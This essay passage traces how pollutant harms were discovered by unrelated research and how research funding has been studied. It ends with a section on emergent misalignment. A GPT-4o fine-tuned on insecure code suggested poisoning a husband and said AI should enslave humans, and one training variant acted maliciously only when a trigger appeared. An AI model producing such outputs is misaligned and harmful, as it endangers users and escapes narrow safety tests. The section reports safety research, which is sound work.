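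Ward based his case for waiting on a calculation that, if governments put off a decision until 1978, worldwide CFC use in the meantime would reduce ozone by at most an extra 0.5 per cent. American spray cans alone would reduce it by just over 0.1 per cent. Ozone naturally thins towards the equator, so for an American this would be like moving about eight miles south.

In September 1976, the National Academy of Sciences reported that governments would probably have to cut back CFCs in spray cans eventually, but broadly agreed that a two-year delay would not do serious damage. But within a month, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, American agencies began announcing plans to phase them out. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s.

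Both calculations came from models that left out the chemistry of the polar stratosphere. Ozone over Antarctica began to fall in the same few years.

### Lead in children's teeth

By 1966 the American government had begun to suspect that Kehoe's threshold was too high. William Stewart, the Surgeon General, told the Senate that lower levels of lead might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women. He mentioned studies linking lead to mental retardation, but these were hard to interpret because blood mainly shows recent exposure, and a child might have absorbed most of the lead years earlier.

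Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, used baby teeth instead. Lead stays in dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, so a tooth that falls out at six or seven preserves a record of lead exposure in early childhood. He and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, near Boston, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. They then selected children with the highest and lowest lead levels in their teeth and had them take psychological tests, without telling the testers which group each child belonged to.

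A 1979 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that 58 children with high lead levels had an average IQ about 4.5 points below that of 100 children with low levels. The high-lead group also did worse on tests of attention and language. Teachers rated over 2,000 pupils and reported more distraction and disorganisation at each higher level of lead.

Children with more lead might have scored lower because their parents were poorer or less educated. Needleman's team considered 39 other factors and adjusted for the ones on which the groups differed, but critics thought the adjustments were inadequate and questioned how the team had chosen the children. In 1983 a panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency said the study neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead harm children. The agency accepted the findings after Needleman reanalysed the data.

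In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for companies in a lawsuit over lead pollution. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him of misconduct in 1992.

Later studies followed children from birth and largely settled whether low levels of lead lower IQ. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven of them, covering 1,333 children. As blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by about 4 points. Kehoe's threshold of 0.08 milligrams per 100 grams of blood is about 80 micrograms per decilitre, at least eight times the levels at which these children were losing IQ points.

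### When petrol changed, blood changed

Needleman's study could not show where the lead in the children's teeth had come from. Chelsea and Somerville had many old houses with lead paint, and children swallow paint dust. To blame petrol, somebody had to show that large amounts of lead from exhaust were reaching people's blood.

The evidence came from the US government's second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which measured blood lead in thousands of Americans between 1976 and 1980. Refiners had begun cutting the lead in petrol in the mid-1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned new cars' exhaust. During the survey, average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, or 37 per cent, while the amount of lead going into petrol fell by about half.

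Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers or traffic policemen were absorbing more lead than before the war, and that the lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since then. Needleman explains that Kehoe's team took more of its early air samples at industrial sites, which could account for the fall. The national survey avoided this problem by using the same methods on people across the country while the amount of leaded petrol was changing.

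Other sources of lead, including solder in food cans, were also declining, so petrol may not explain the whole drop in blood lead. But the timing and size of the drop make it very likely that petrol was a major source. By the next national survey, from 1988 to 1991, the average had fallen to 2.8 micrograms.

### A theory that passed its first test

When Rowland and Molina made their predictions about CFCs, nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. The first proof came from air samples collected by balloon in 1975, which Rowland found to match the predictions. The samples confirmed that CFC-11 reached the stratosphere and that sunlight broke it apart there, but they did not confirm that ozone was disappearing.

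Detecting the ozone loss itself was harder, because ozone varies a great deal from season to season and year to year, and the theory predicted only a small change at first. In *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), the Chemical Manufacturers Association's research panel reported that total ozone had, if anything, risen slightly. As late as 1985, statistical studies of the northern hemisphere found no significant loss.

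These studies treated each station's record as a single series. In 1986 Rowland and Neil Harris took the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which went back to 1931, and analysed each calendar month separately. Ozone there varies much more from year to year in winter than in summer, so a loss that affected only some months could go undetected in the combined figures. They found significantly less ozone after 1970 in several autumn and winter months. An international panel then found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with at least 22 years of data.

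### The hole over Halley Bay

By then scientists had found a much larger loss in Antarctica. British researchers had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since 1956, in preparation for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of basic research. Their instrument compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. When there is less ozone overhead, more of the first wavelength reaches the ground.

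In 1977 Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey, where he worked through a backlog of readings on paper. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an account from the British public research funder UKRI, says he compared recent values with older ones for an open day. He expected them to match, which would let him reassure visitors that spray cans and Concorde were safe. They didn't, and further work showed that the difference wasn't limited to one odd year.

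The average ozone level in October, which is spring in Antarctica, had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to under 200 in 1984. At ground-level pressure, 300 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick. Shanklin, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner published the figures in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible. Satellite measurements soon showed that the loss covered the whole south polar region.

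Shanklin made his comparison to check for a specific harm, which he expected to rule out, but the observers taking measurements in 1956 had no reason to think that CFCs threatened ozone. He attributes the discovery to having an unbroken record from before the damage started. Twenty years of routine readings had looked like a poor investment for anyone who wanted exciting results. UKRI cites a Deloitte estimate that without this discovery, the international agreement on CFCs would have come five to ten years later.

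### Tying the hole to chlorine

Scientists proposed three kinds of explanation for the hole. Air movements over Antarctica might have changed, natural chemicals such as nitrogen oxides might have destroyed the ozone, or chlorine from CFCs might have destroyed it. The stratosphere had also become colder in spring, which seemed to support the first explanation, but the cooling came after the ozone loss. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air warmed more slowly at the end of winter.

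The chlorine cycle that Rowland and Molina had described could not explain the hole either. It needs free oxygen atoms, and there are very few of them in the lower polar stratosphere. Chemists had to find another route:

1. In the dark winter the air cools to about −80°C and thin clouds form.
2. On the surface of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone, react to release chlorine gas.
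3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms.
4. Two chlorine atoms destroy two ozone molecules and become two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO).
5. The two ClO molecules join together, and sunlight breaks the pair apart and frees both chlorine atoms again.

The net reaction is 2 O3 → 3 O2, and it requires no free oxygen atoms. The clouds also remove nitrogen compounds that would otherwise bind the ClO.

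If this was right, the air inside the hole should contain a lot of ClO. In 1986 Susan Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo, Antarctica, that detected high levels of it from the ground, at the altitudes where ozone was disappearing. In 1987 the chemist Jim Anderson measured ClO using a high-altitude ER-2 aircraft that flew from southern Chile into the polar air.

On 23 August, a few days after the sun had returned, the aircraft found ClO at parts per billion but almost no change in ozone. On 16 September, ClO levels were similar, but about two-thirds of the ozone had gone. Along the edge of the hole, ozone dropped wherever ClO rose. Changes in air movement could explain the fall in ozone, but would not easily explain why ClO was already at that level before ozone fell.

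Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had these results, on the day of the second flight, and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Du Pont had already dropped its opposition to limits in 1986. It still saw no immediate hazard, but it said that worldwide use was growing again and that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth.

### How long each step took

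By 1983, researchers had proved both lead's effect on children and its link to petrol. The dating involves some judgement, because Henderson had feared lead in 1925 and Chow and Patterson had published provisional calculations about it in 1962.

| Step | Leaded petrol | Years since last step | CFCs | Years since last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the market | 1923 | – | 1930 | – |
| Detection | About 1950, Patterson's zircons | 27 | 1970, Lovelock's air samples | 40 |
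| Recognition | 1965, Patterson's warning | 15 | 1974, Rowland and Molina | 4 |
| Proof | 1983, children's IQ and blood surveys | 18 | 1987, Antarctic flights | 13 |
| Phase-out in rich countries | 1996, US ban for road vehicles | 13 | 1996, deadline for industrial countries | 9 |
| Phase-out worldwide | 2021, last sales for cars, in Algeria | 25 | 2010 | 14 |

For both products, the longest delay came before anyone detected anything. After that, work on CFCs moved faster, partly because Rowland heard about Lovelock's results early, while Patterson had to work out mostly by himself what the lead contaminating his samples meant.

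Governments also began to act before the proof was complete. They restricted CFCs in spray cans about a decade before the Antarctic flights, and American refiners were already reducing the lead in gasoline when Needleman published his study.

### The damage now

Nriagu estimates that Americans burned over 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben combined blood surveys with records of leaded petrol use to estimate the effect on people alive in 2015. They calculated that more than 170 million Americans had had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre in their blood as young children. They estimated that lead exposure had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person, and by about 6 points each for people born in the late 1960s.

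The figures are rough, especially for people who grew up before the national surveys. Blood tests cannot show whether lead came from petrol, paint or another source, so the total may overstate the loss from petrol. Even if petrol caused only half of it, the loss would be over 400 million IQ points.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's bulletin of September 2025 repeated the forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. NASA and the American weather agency NOAA ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, but one small hole is weak evidence of recovery because its size also depends on the weather. UKRI expects full recovery somewhat later, after 2070. The recovery depends on countries keeping to the Montreal Protocol. When CFC levels recently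 stopped falling as fast as they should have, scientists traced this to new emissions from China, and the Chinese government acted to stop them.

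## How common such discoveries are, and how unrelated

Lead and CFCs are only two cases, and people may retell them because they make good stories. If research that isn't looking for harms generally reveals ones nobody had measured, other pollutants should have similar histories. Several seem to, since scientists found acid rain, PCBs, fluorine compounds in human blood, bisphenol A and floating plastic while working on something else. In two of these cases, though, the scientists were already investigating another suspected poison.

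### Acid rain at Hubbard Brook

In 1963 Gene Likens, an ecologist at Dartmouth College, began studying a forest at Hubbard Brook, New Hampshire, with three colleagues. They wanted to know how water and nutrients passed through the forest, so they analysed the rain that fell on it and the streams that ran out. In The World's *One of the largest ‘test tubes’ in science is an 8,000-acre forest* (2016), Likens compares this to a doctor testing a patient's blood and urine. If the chemistry of the stream changed, or wasn't what they expected, something might be happening in the forest.

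A rain sample from July 1963 was about 100 times more acidic than the team expected, and they wondered whether they had made a mistake. The first samples had an average pH of about 4.1, according to the Cary Institute's *Acid Rain*, while CBS News' *What happened to acid rain* gives the pH of normal rain as 5.2. Acidity rises tenfold for each step down the pH scale, so the average sample was about thirteen times as acidic as normal rain, and only the most acidic came near a hundred times.

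Likens did not know where the acid came from or how long it had been falling. He later set up collecting stations around the Finger Lakes in New York, where similar results gave him his first clue that the problem went beyond Hubbard Brook. About ten years after the first samples, he and Herbert Bormann published a paper in *Science* linking the acid to the burning of coal and oil.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Gene E. Likens Oral History Transcript* (2024) calls this a "co-discovery". Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist, had warned in the late 1960s that acid rain was damaging Swedish lakes.

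His question was close to one about harm, though he had no particular harm in mind. In the same way, a doctor who orders routine blood tests is looking for signs of illness, even if he does not suspect a particular disease.

### PCBs in Swedish wildlife

In the mid-1960s Sören Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, was looking for the pesticide DDT in wildlife. Stockholm University's *In Memoriam* recounts that unknown substances kept appearing on his charts beside the DDT. His electron capture detector, which Lovelock had invented, responded to these substances as well as to DDT because both contain a lot of chlorine. Jensen used a mass spectrometer to identify them as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), stable chlorine compounds that manufacturers put in electrical equipment, paint and sealants.

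New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966) described his concern that PCBs were entering the air from industrial smoke and burning rubbish, then passing through water and fish to people. He had found them in about 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in a dead eagle, and in hair from himself, his wife and their five-month-old daughter. The magazine said PCBs were as poisonous as DDT.

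Jensen was already looking for one chlorine compound that might be harming wildlife when he found another. His case suggests that people who test for a specific pollutant should use instruments that can also detect other substances, and investigate any results they can't explain.

### Fluorine compounds in human blood

Donald Taves, an American public health doctor, wanted to know how fluoride in drinking water affected people with kidney disease. *The Discovery and Analysis of PFAS (‘Forever Chemicals’) in Human Blood* (Travis, 2024) describes how this question led him to a different contaminant.

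Taves needed a reliable way to measure fluoride in blood. Wallace Armstrong and Leon Singer, at the University of Minnesota, had found no difference in blood fluoride between people in towns that added fluoride to their water and people in towns that did not. This worried Taves, who expected people who drank more fluoride to have more of it in their blood.

In 1966 Taves reported that blood contained only about a tenth as much fluoride as Singer and Armstrong had said. They repeated their work and stood by their figure. By 1968 Taves had found out how both results could be right. Singer and Armstrong had burnt their samples to ash, which broke apart some larger molecule and released its fluoride. Without the burning, a chemist measured only the loose fluoride. When Taves tested his own blood, 80 to 90 per cent of the fluoride appeared only after he had ashed the sample. He suspected that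 the larger molecule was a fluorocarbon, a very stable compound of carbon and fluorine.

Taves's student Warren Guy took up the problem. Guy, Taves and Brey (1975), in *Organic Fluorocompounds in Human Plasma*, analysed plasma, the liquid part of blood, from 106 people in five cities:

| City | Fluoride in water (parts per million) | Loose fluoride in plasma (micromoles per litre) | Bound fluorine in plasma (micromoles per litre) |
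|---|---|---|---|
| Albany, New York | under 0.1 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Corpus Christi, Texas | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Rochester, New York | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| Hillsboro, Texas | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Andrews, Texas | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

Loose fluoride rose with the amount of fluoride in the water, as Taves had expected. Bound fluorine did not, so it was coming from somewhere else. (The high figure for Hillsboro comes from only four people.) Bound fluorine was measurable in 104 of the 106 samples, but earlier tests on the blood of eleven kinds of animal had found none.

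Guy's team purified the main compound from 20 litres of pooled plasma. Its structure resembled that of industrial chemicals used in water and oil repellents for fabric and leather, in waxed paper and in floor wax. These chemicals belong to the family now called PFAS, or "forever chemicals".

Guy and his colleagues had detected an industrial contaminant in almost everyone they tested, but they were not alarmed. They searched three databases and found nothing about whether the compounds were toxic. They noted that other chemicals are usually not toxic at such low concentrations, and that the amount in people's blood might have fallen since the late 1950s. Lovelock had drawn a similar conclusion about CFCs two years earlier.

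In August 1975 Guy telephoned 3M, an American maker of these chemicals, for help identifying the compound. By November a 3M chemist had matched it to PFOS, which 3M manufactured. Travis writes that the company did not tell Guy or Taves. In 1976 it tested its own staff and found 50 to 1,000 times the normal level. 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making some of its stain repellents because of contamination in the general population's blood, 32 years after Taves reported the bound fluorine.

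### Flasks, mouse cages and floating plastic

Two laboratories came across bisphenol A, a building block of hard polycarbonate plastic, by accident. In the early 1990s David Feldman and his colleagues at Stanford were testing whether yeast makes the hormone oestrogen. They found an oestrogen-like substance in their cultures, but it was still there when they left out the yeast. It was bisphenol A, which their polycarbonate flasks released when sterilised with heat. Feldman's team could see at once why this might matter, because chemists had known since the 1930s that bisphenol A acts like a weak oestrogen.

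In 1998 Patricia Hunt, a geneticist in Ohio, was studying why the eggs of older females are more likely to have the wrong number of chromosomes. The share of eggs with badly arranged chromosomes in her untreated mice suddenly jumped from 1 or 2 per cent to about 40 per cent. She discovered that someone had washed the plastic cages and water bottles with a harsh detergent, which had made them release bisphenol A. Hunt then set out to test the chemical's effects. She damaged cages on purpose and gave mice measured doses, and published the results in 2003. Regulators still disagree about whether the small amounts people take in are harmful.

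Edward Carpenter, a biologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, was towing a fine net across the Sargasso Sea in 1971 to collect floating weed and the creatures living among it. The net also picked up bits of plastic. In 1972 he and K. L. Smith reported an average of about 3,500 pieces per square kilometre. They suggested that the plastic might be carrying PCBs into sea animals, and they expected the amount of plastic to grow. Detecting it took no special instrument or theory, but few scientists studied ocean plastic for the next thirty years.

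The time between detecting a substance and recognizing its danger seems to have depended on what people already knew about it. Jensen knew that PCBs resembled DDT, and Feldman knew that bisphenol A acted like a hormone, so both saw a possible danger immediately. Guy found nothing in the published literature about the health effects of fluorocarbons, and Lovelock had only tests showing that CFCs were safe to breathe. An unexpected measurement is more useful if somebody has already studied what the substance does to living things, and much of that study is targeted research.

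### Four types of lucky discovery

Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has tried to sort out what people mean when they call a discovery serendipitous. *Serendipity* (Yaqub 2016, published in *Research Policy* in 2018) starts from the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who had collected stories of such discoveries for decades. Yaqub gathered 118 examples and dropped eight in which two people had merely made the same discovery at once.

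He sorted them by asking whether the researcher had a definite problem in mind, and what kind of problem the discovery solved:

| Type | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | A targeted search solved its own problem by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat, then let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | A targeted search solved a different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas accident in 1943 noticed that it lowered soldiers' white blood cell counts, which led to chemotherapy |
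| Bushian | An untargeted search solved a problem that people already had | A dentist watched a man on laughing gas injure his leg without feeling it, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | An untargeted search produced an answer to a later problem | A chemist dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and after hearing about car accidents he turned it into safety glass |

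Yaqub's "targeted" is broader than "aimed" because it covers any search with a definite goal. Patterson's attempt to date the Earth was therefore targeted but not aimed.

By Yaqub's rules, the pollution cases come out like this:

| Who and what | The question | Aimed at a harm? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson, lead | How old is the Earth? | No | Walpolian |
| Lovelock, CFCs | Where has this air come from? | Partly | Walpolian |
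| Rowland and Molina, CFCs | What finally happens to these gases? | No | Walpolian, but only just |
| Likens, acid rain | How do water and nutrients move through a forest? | No | Stephanian |
| Jensen, PCBs | How much DDT is in wildlife? | Yes | Walpolian |
| Taves, PFAS | How does fluoride affect people with kidney disease? | Yes | Walpolian |
| Feldman, bisphenol A | Does yeast make oestrogen? | No | Walpolian |
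| Hunt, bisphenol A | Why do older eggs have chromosome errors? | No, though it was about a health problem | Walpolian |
| Carpenter, plastic | What lives on the surface of the sea? | No | Stephanian |

Some of these labels are debatable. Likens could count as Bushian, since acid rain was already hurting lakes before anyone in America had noticed it. Rowland and Molina are a borderline case because the harm followed directly from the answer to their own question. Yaqub warns that the label can also depend on the period examined. Goodyear's moment at the stove looks like an accident if one ignores the ten years before it. Patterson's research likewise looks unaimed if one stops in 1955, though it looks aimed if one starts in 1964.

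Even so, most of the cases are Walpolian. These scientists had a definite question and a strong idea of what the answer should be, so they noticed when a measurement didn't fit. Patterson knew how much lead his zircons should contain, Taves knew that blood fluoride should vary with the fluoride in the water supply, and Hunt knew what a normal mouse egg looked like. Yaqub argues that a surprise must contradict an expectation, because otherwise it is only chance.

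He also discusses the idea, held by the biologist Salvador Luria, that somewhat untidy experiments are useful as long as the scientist knows where they are untidy and can trace a surprise back to its cause. Hunt's discovery fits this idea, since it began with the wrong detergent. Patterson's career is a good argument against it, because he could see the lead in the environment only after he had cleaned his laboratory more thoroughly than anyone else.

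Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for funding basic research or weaken the case for funding targeted research. If lucky discoveries are just as common in targeted research, they are a weaker reason to fund other kinds. He also concludes from the Walpolian type that agencies with a practical mission should have a broad remit. Jensen and Taves are good examples, since both were studying one suspected danger and had enough freedom to pursue a different one.

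### Unrelated question, field or funder

Calling a discovery the result of unrelated research may mean that the scientist was asking about something else, worked in a distant field, or was funded by someone with no interest in the harm. Each meaning would support a different policy. If only the question was unrelated, funders could let scientists who study pollution follow up odd results. The discoveries would justify funding distant fields only if they came from such fields.

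Most of these scientists worked in fields related to the harms they found. Jensen was an environmental chemist, Taves had trained in public health, and Likens was an ecologist. Feldman studied hormones and Hunt studied eggs, both of which bisphenol A seems to affect. The clearest exceptions are Patterson, a geochemist, and Rowland, a radiochemist who entered atmospheric chemistry by asking about CFCs.

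Even these two men's fields were related to what they discovered. Rowland's group had already worked with chlorine and fluorine. Patterson was measuring minute amounts of lead, and the pollutant he found was lead. Lovelock's detector was exceptionally sensitive to chlorine and fluorine compounds, and Taves had spent years measuring fluoride. A geochemist who dated rocks by another element would have been much less likely to notice the lead from car exhausts. Patterson, Lovelock and Taves each had an unusually good way of measuring the substance they found or something chemically close to it.

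Funders are harder to classify. The Atomic Energy Commission had no interest in leaded petrol or the ozone layer, but it paid for Patterson's early work and for Rowland's study of CFCs. Yaqub points out that a result may surprise the researcher without surprising the funder, or the reverse. He adds that grant proposals can mislead historians, because applicants write what they think will get the money. Harrison Brown, for example, promised uranium in his proposals, which would wrongly suggest that Patterson was a uranium researcher who found the age of the Earth by accident.

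Being a related funder did not guarantee better judgement either. The council that turned Lovelock down was responsible for environmental research.

### Counting only the winners

The cases above are a poor sample for estimating how often scientists studying something else find environmental harms, because people collected only the successes. Nobody has written the history of a geochemist who dated meteorites for ten years and discovered nothing about pollution, although there must have been many such geochemists.

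An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are five famous cases in which unaimed research found a serious harm, and that an average project costs $500,000. The number of unaimed projects that might have found one depends on which fields and years one includes:

| | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Famous discoveries | 5 | 5 |
| Unaimed projects | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
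| Projects per discovery | 200 | 200,000 |
| Cost per discovery | $100 million | $100 billion |

Suppose that aimed research found 20 harms in 10,000 projects of the same size, or one in every 500. Unaimed research would then be two and a half times as productive as aimed research on the narrow count, but only 1/400 as productive on the wide count. Both counts use the same five stories, so telling those stories more carefully cannot show which count is closer to the truth.

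The number of discoveries is uncertain too. If only one in ten becomes famous, there were 50, and the wide count rises to one in 20,000. Many may have been lost. Singer and Armstrong had been unknowingly measuring fluorine from PFAS in their ashed samples since about 1959. If Taves had not argued with them, their figures would probably have remained slightly puzzling results about fluoride. Yaqub gives a similar case from medicine, in which a student reported that a secretion from the pancreas controlled the body's sugar, but his supervisor cut the finding.

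Some of the famous stories may not be true. Merton suspected that many of his were exaggerated or legendary. He wrote himself notes to check them, but in most cases he never became sure either way.

It is also unclear what counts as one discovery. Yaqub counts eight lucky discoveries on the path from a Peruvian malaria remedy to mass-produced penicillin, but admits that someone else might count more. The history of CFCs could be one discovery, or several if we count Lovelock's detector and Crutzen's nitrogen cycle separately.

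Harms that nobody has found are also missing. Slow damage to soil fungi, for example, will not appear on any list if all kinds of research tend to overlook it. A list of known harms therefore cannot show which kind of research would be better at finding the rest, even though it can show which kind has found more so far.

### Harms that people found by looking

A fair comparison also needs cases where research aimed at a problem found the harm first. In the late 1940s Britain's Medical Research Council asked Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill to find out why deaths from lung cancer were rising. Doll thought car exhaust or the tar on new roads might be responsible. They asked hospital patients with lung cancer, and similar patients with other diseases, about their homes, jobs, smoking and other parts of their lives. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of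 the 649 men in the other group. Doll and Hill published in 1950, a few months after two American researchers who were also trying to explain lung cancer had reached a similar result. German doctors investigating the disease had reported the link before and during the war.

Targeted research also revealed the harm of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. In 1970 an Italian doctor, Pierluigi Viola, reported tumours in rats that had breathed very large amounts of it. He had been trying to reproduce a different harm, a bone disease known to affect workers. European manufacturers then paid Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, to run a larger experiment. By late 1972 he had found a rare liver cancer in rats that breathed 250 parts per million, half the limit for American workplaces. The companies kept the result quiet. In January 1974 an American manufacturer disclosed that several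 of its workers had died of the same cancer.

The selection effect applies to these stories as well, because most aimed studies find nothing memorable. But it probably hides more of the successes of aimed research than of unaimed research. When a routine animal test shows that a new compound is poisonous, the company usually drops it, so the harm never happens and nobody writes about it. Unaimed research tends to find harms that are already widespread, and those make better stories.

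### What studies of research funding measured

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who drew up a plan for American science at the end of the Second World War, argued that important discoveries often come from experiments done for quite different purposes. Several funders and researchers have since tried to test this with numbers.

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, in which teams of scientists and engineers traced the origins of 20 weapons systems. They identified about 700 advances that had made the weapons better than their predecessors. They classed 91 per cent of these as technology and 9 per cent as science, and almost all the science was directed at a practical need. Undirected science accounted for 0.3 per cent of the advances, or about two. Critics replied that the teams had mostly looked back only about twenty years. The count therefore left out much older physics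 that the weapons also relied on.

TRACES, a 1968 study commissioned by the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, looked further back. It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, through about 50 years of earlier work. Of some 340 key events, about 70 per cent were research done without a practical aim, and this work was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Each study thus favoured the kind of research that the agency paying for it already funded. TRACES also covered only five innovations, and it gave every event the same weight, whether essential or merely helpful.

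Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. They then picked out 529 papers essential to those advances. In 1976 they reported that 41 per cent of the papers described work that was not about clinical medicine at the time. The result depended heavily on which papers the two men considered essential. When Jonathan Grant and colleagues reassessed the study in 2003, they could not reproduce its method reliably, and they found a much smaller share of basic research in their own analysis of care for newborn babies.

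All three studies started with successes and worked backwards. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used a better design that started with the money. Quirks in the scoring rules of the US National Institutes of Health had given some areas of research more funding than others of similar quality. The economists used these differences to estimate what the extra money produced. Another $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, and roughly half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

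That is fairly strong evidence that research benefits are hard to predict. But the grants were for named diseases, so they fit Yaqub's Walpolian type and provide little evidence about research with no practical goal. Counting patents also misses many benefits and includes some inventions worth very little.

Philippe Grandjean and colleagues (2011) searched almost 120,000 articles that 78 environmental journals published between 2000 and 2009, and counted the chemicals each article covered. The twenty most common were mostly familiar ones such as metals, PCBs and benzene, and each of the twenty appeared in at least 2,000 articles. Chemicals that regulators considered a priority because too little was known about them appeared very rarely. Grandjean's team suggested that scientists keep studying certain substances because other scientists already have.

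This supports the complaint that scientists doing aimed research are slow to look in new places, but it does not show that those doing unaimed research look in better ones. Some of the attention to familiar pollutants is also reasonable, since lead, for example, was still poisoning children in 2009.

None of these studies shows how often researchers discover a harm. Project Hindsight, TRACES and Comroe and Dripps left out the projects that led nowhere, so they had no total from which to calculate a rate. Azoulay and his colleagues had a total, but they counted patents, and nobody patents a discovery that an existing product is dangerous. Grandjean's team counted what scientists were studying rather than what they found.

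A study could answer the question by taking a random sample of old grants, both aimed and unaimed, and checking whether the research each one funded had found a previously unknown harm. The sample would have to be very large. If only one unaimed project in 20,000 finds a serious harm, a sample of a thousand would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing no such project.

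## Findings about AI models made without looking for a hazard

The argument for AI funders assumes that whatever made unaimed research fruitful for lead and CFCs also applies to AI models. One way to test this is to look at how people first noticed surprising faults in AI models. The best-documented fault, emergent misalignment, was found during a study of something else, which supports the comparison. But the study took place at an organisation devoted to AI safety, so the researchers were more like Sören Jensen, who found PCBs while looking for DDT, than like Clair Patterson, who was dating meteorites.

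A large language model, the AI model behind chatbots, gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Its makers then train it to play a helpful assistant. A model is aligned if it behaves as its makers and users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour.

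### A score of 40 out of 100

In 2024 Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley run by Owain Evans, was studying whether language models can describe behaviour they have learned. In one experiment, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50 per cent chance of $100 to a certain $50. The examples never used words like "risk", but the model afterwards described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

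The team wanted a second behaviour to test. Evans told AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, that he suggested insecure code, meaning code with flaws a hacker could exploit. The AI company Anthropic had already made a set of examples for an earlier study of models with hidden bad behaviour. So although the team was studying self-knowledge, its examples came from research that was looking for a hazard.

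The fine-tuned model's ratings of itself seemed to reflect what it had learned. When asked to rate the security of its code out of 100, it gave a score of 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, much lower than the original model's rating.

Jan Betley was the first to realise what was going on. In a reply quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the finding, he explained that models had so far described their learned behaviour quite well, so when this one described itself as misaligned, he thought the team should check whether it was.

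His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to provide. When the researchers then tried harmless questions, the model recommended expired medication as a cure for boredom and wrote that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

A tester evaluating a model for hazards might ask it how to make napalm, and a tester who made only that request would have passed this model. Midgley's refrigerant passed its tests on guinea pigs in much the same way.

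### Ruling out a broken model

Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy fine-tuning on one narrow task can leave a model incoherent on everything else, and the shocking answers might have been noise. To check, the team compared several versions of the training data.

The original set contained 6,000 examples. In each one a user, apparently a beginner, asked for some code, such as a function to copy a file. The assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. The comparisons came out as follows:

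| Training examples | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning | Sometimes malicious |
| The same requests, with secure code | Almost always normal |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for a class on computer security | Mostly normal |
| Compliance with dangerous requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Malicious much less often than with insecure code |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request | Malicious only when the trigger appeared |
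| Sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Sometimes malicious |

The secure-code version shows that training on code was not the cause. Evans put its rate of bad answers at 1 or 2 per cent at most, which might be ordinary randomness. The classroom version is more informative, because the code was still insecure and only the request had changed. The bad answers apparently came from training the assistant to give flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it and might use it.

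The model also still worked. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only slightly, though it did worse on a coding test.

### How often it happened

Betley, Daniel Tan and their colleagues published the result in February 2025. *Nature* published a revised version in January 2026, and Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) summarises it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

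The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers featured because these tended to bring out the bad behaviour. On a larger set they had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.9 per cent, which is the fairer estimate of how often the model would behave badly when asked a neutral question.

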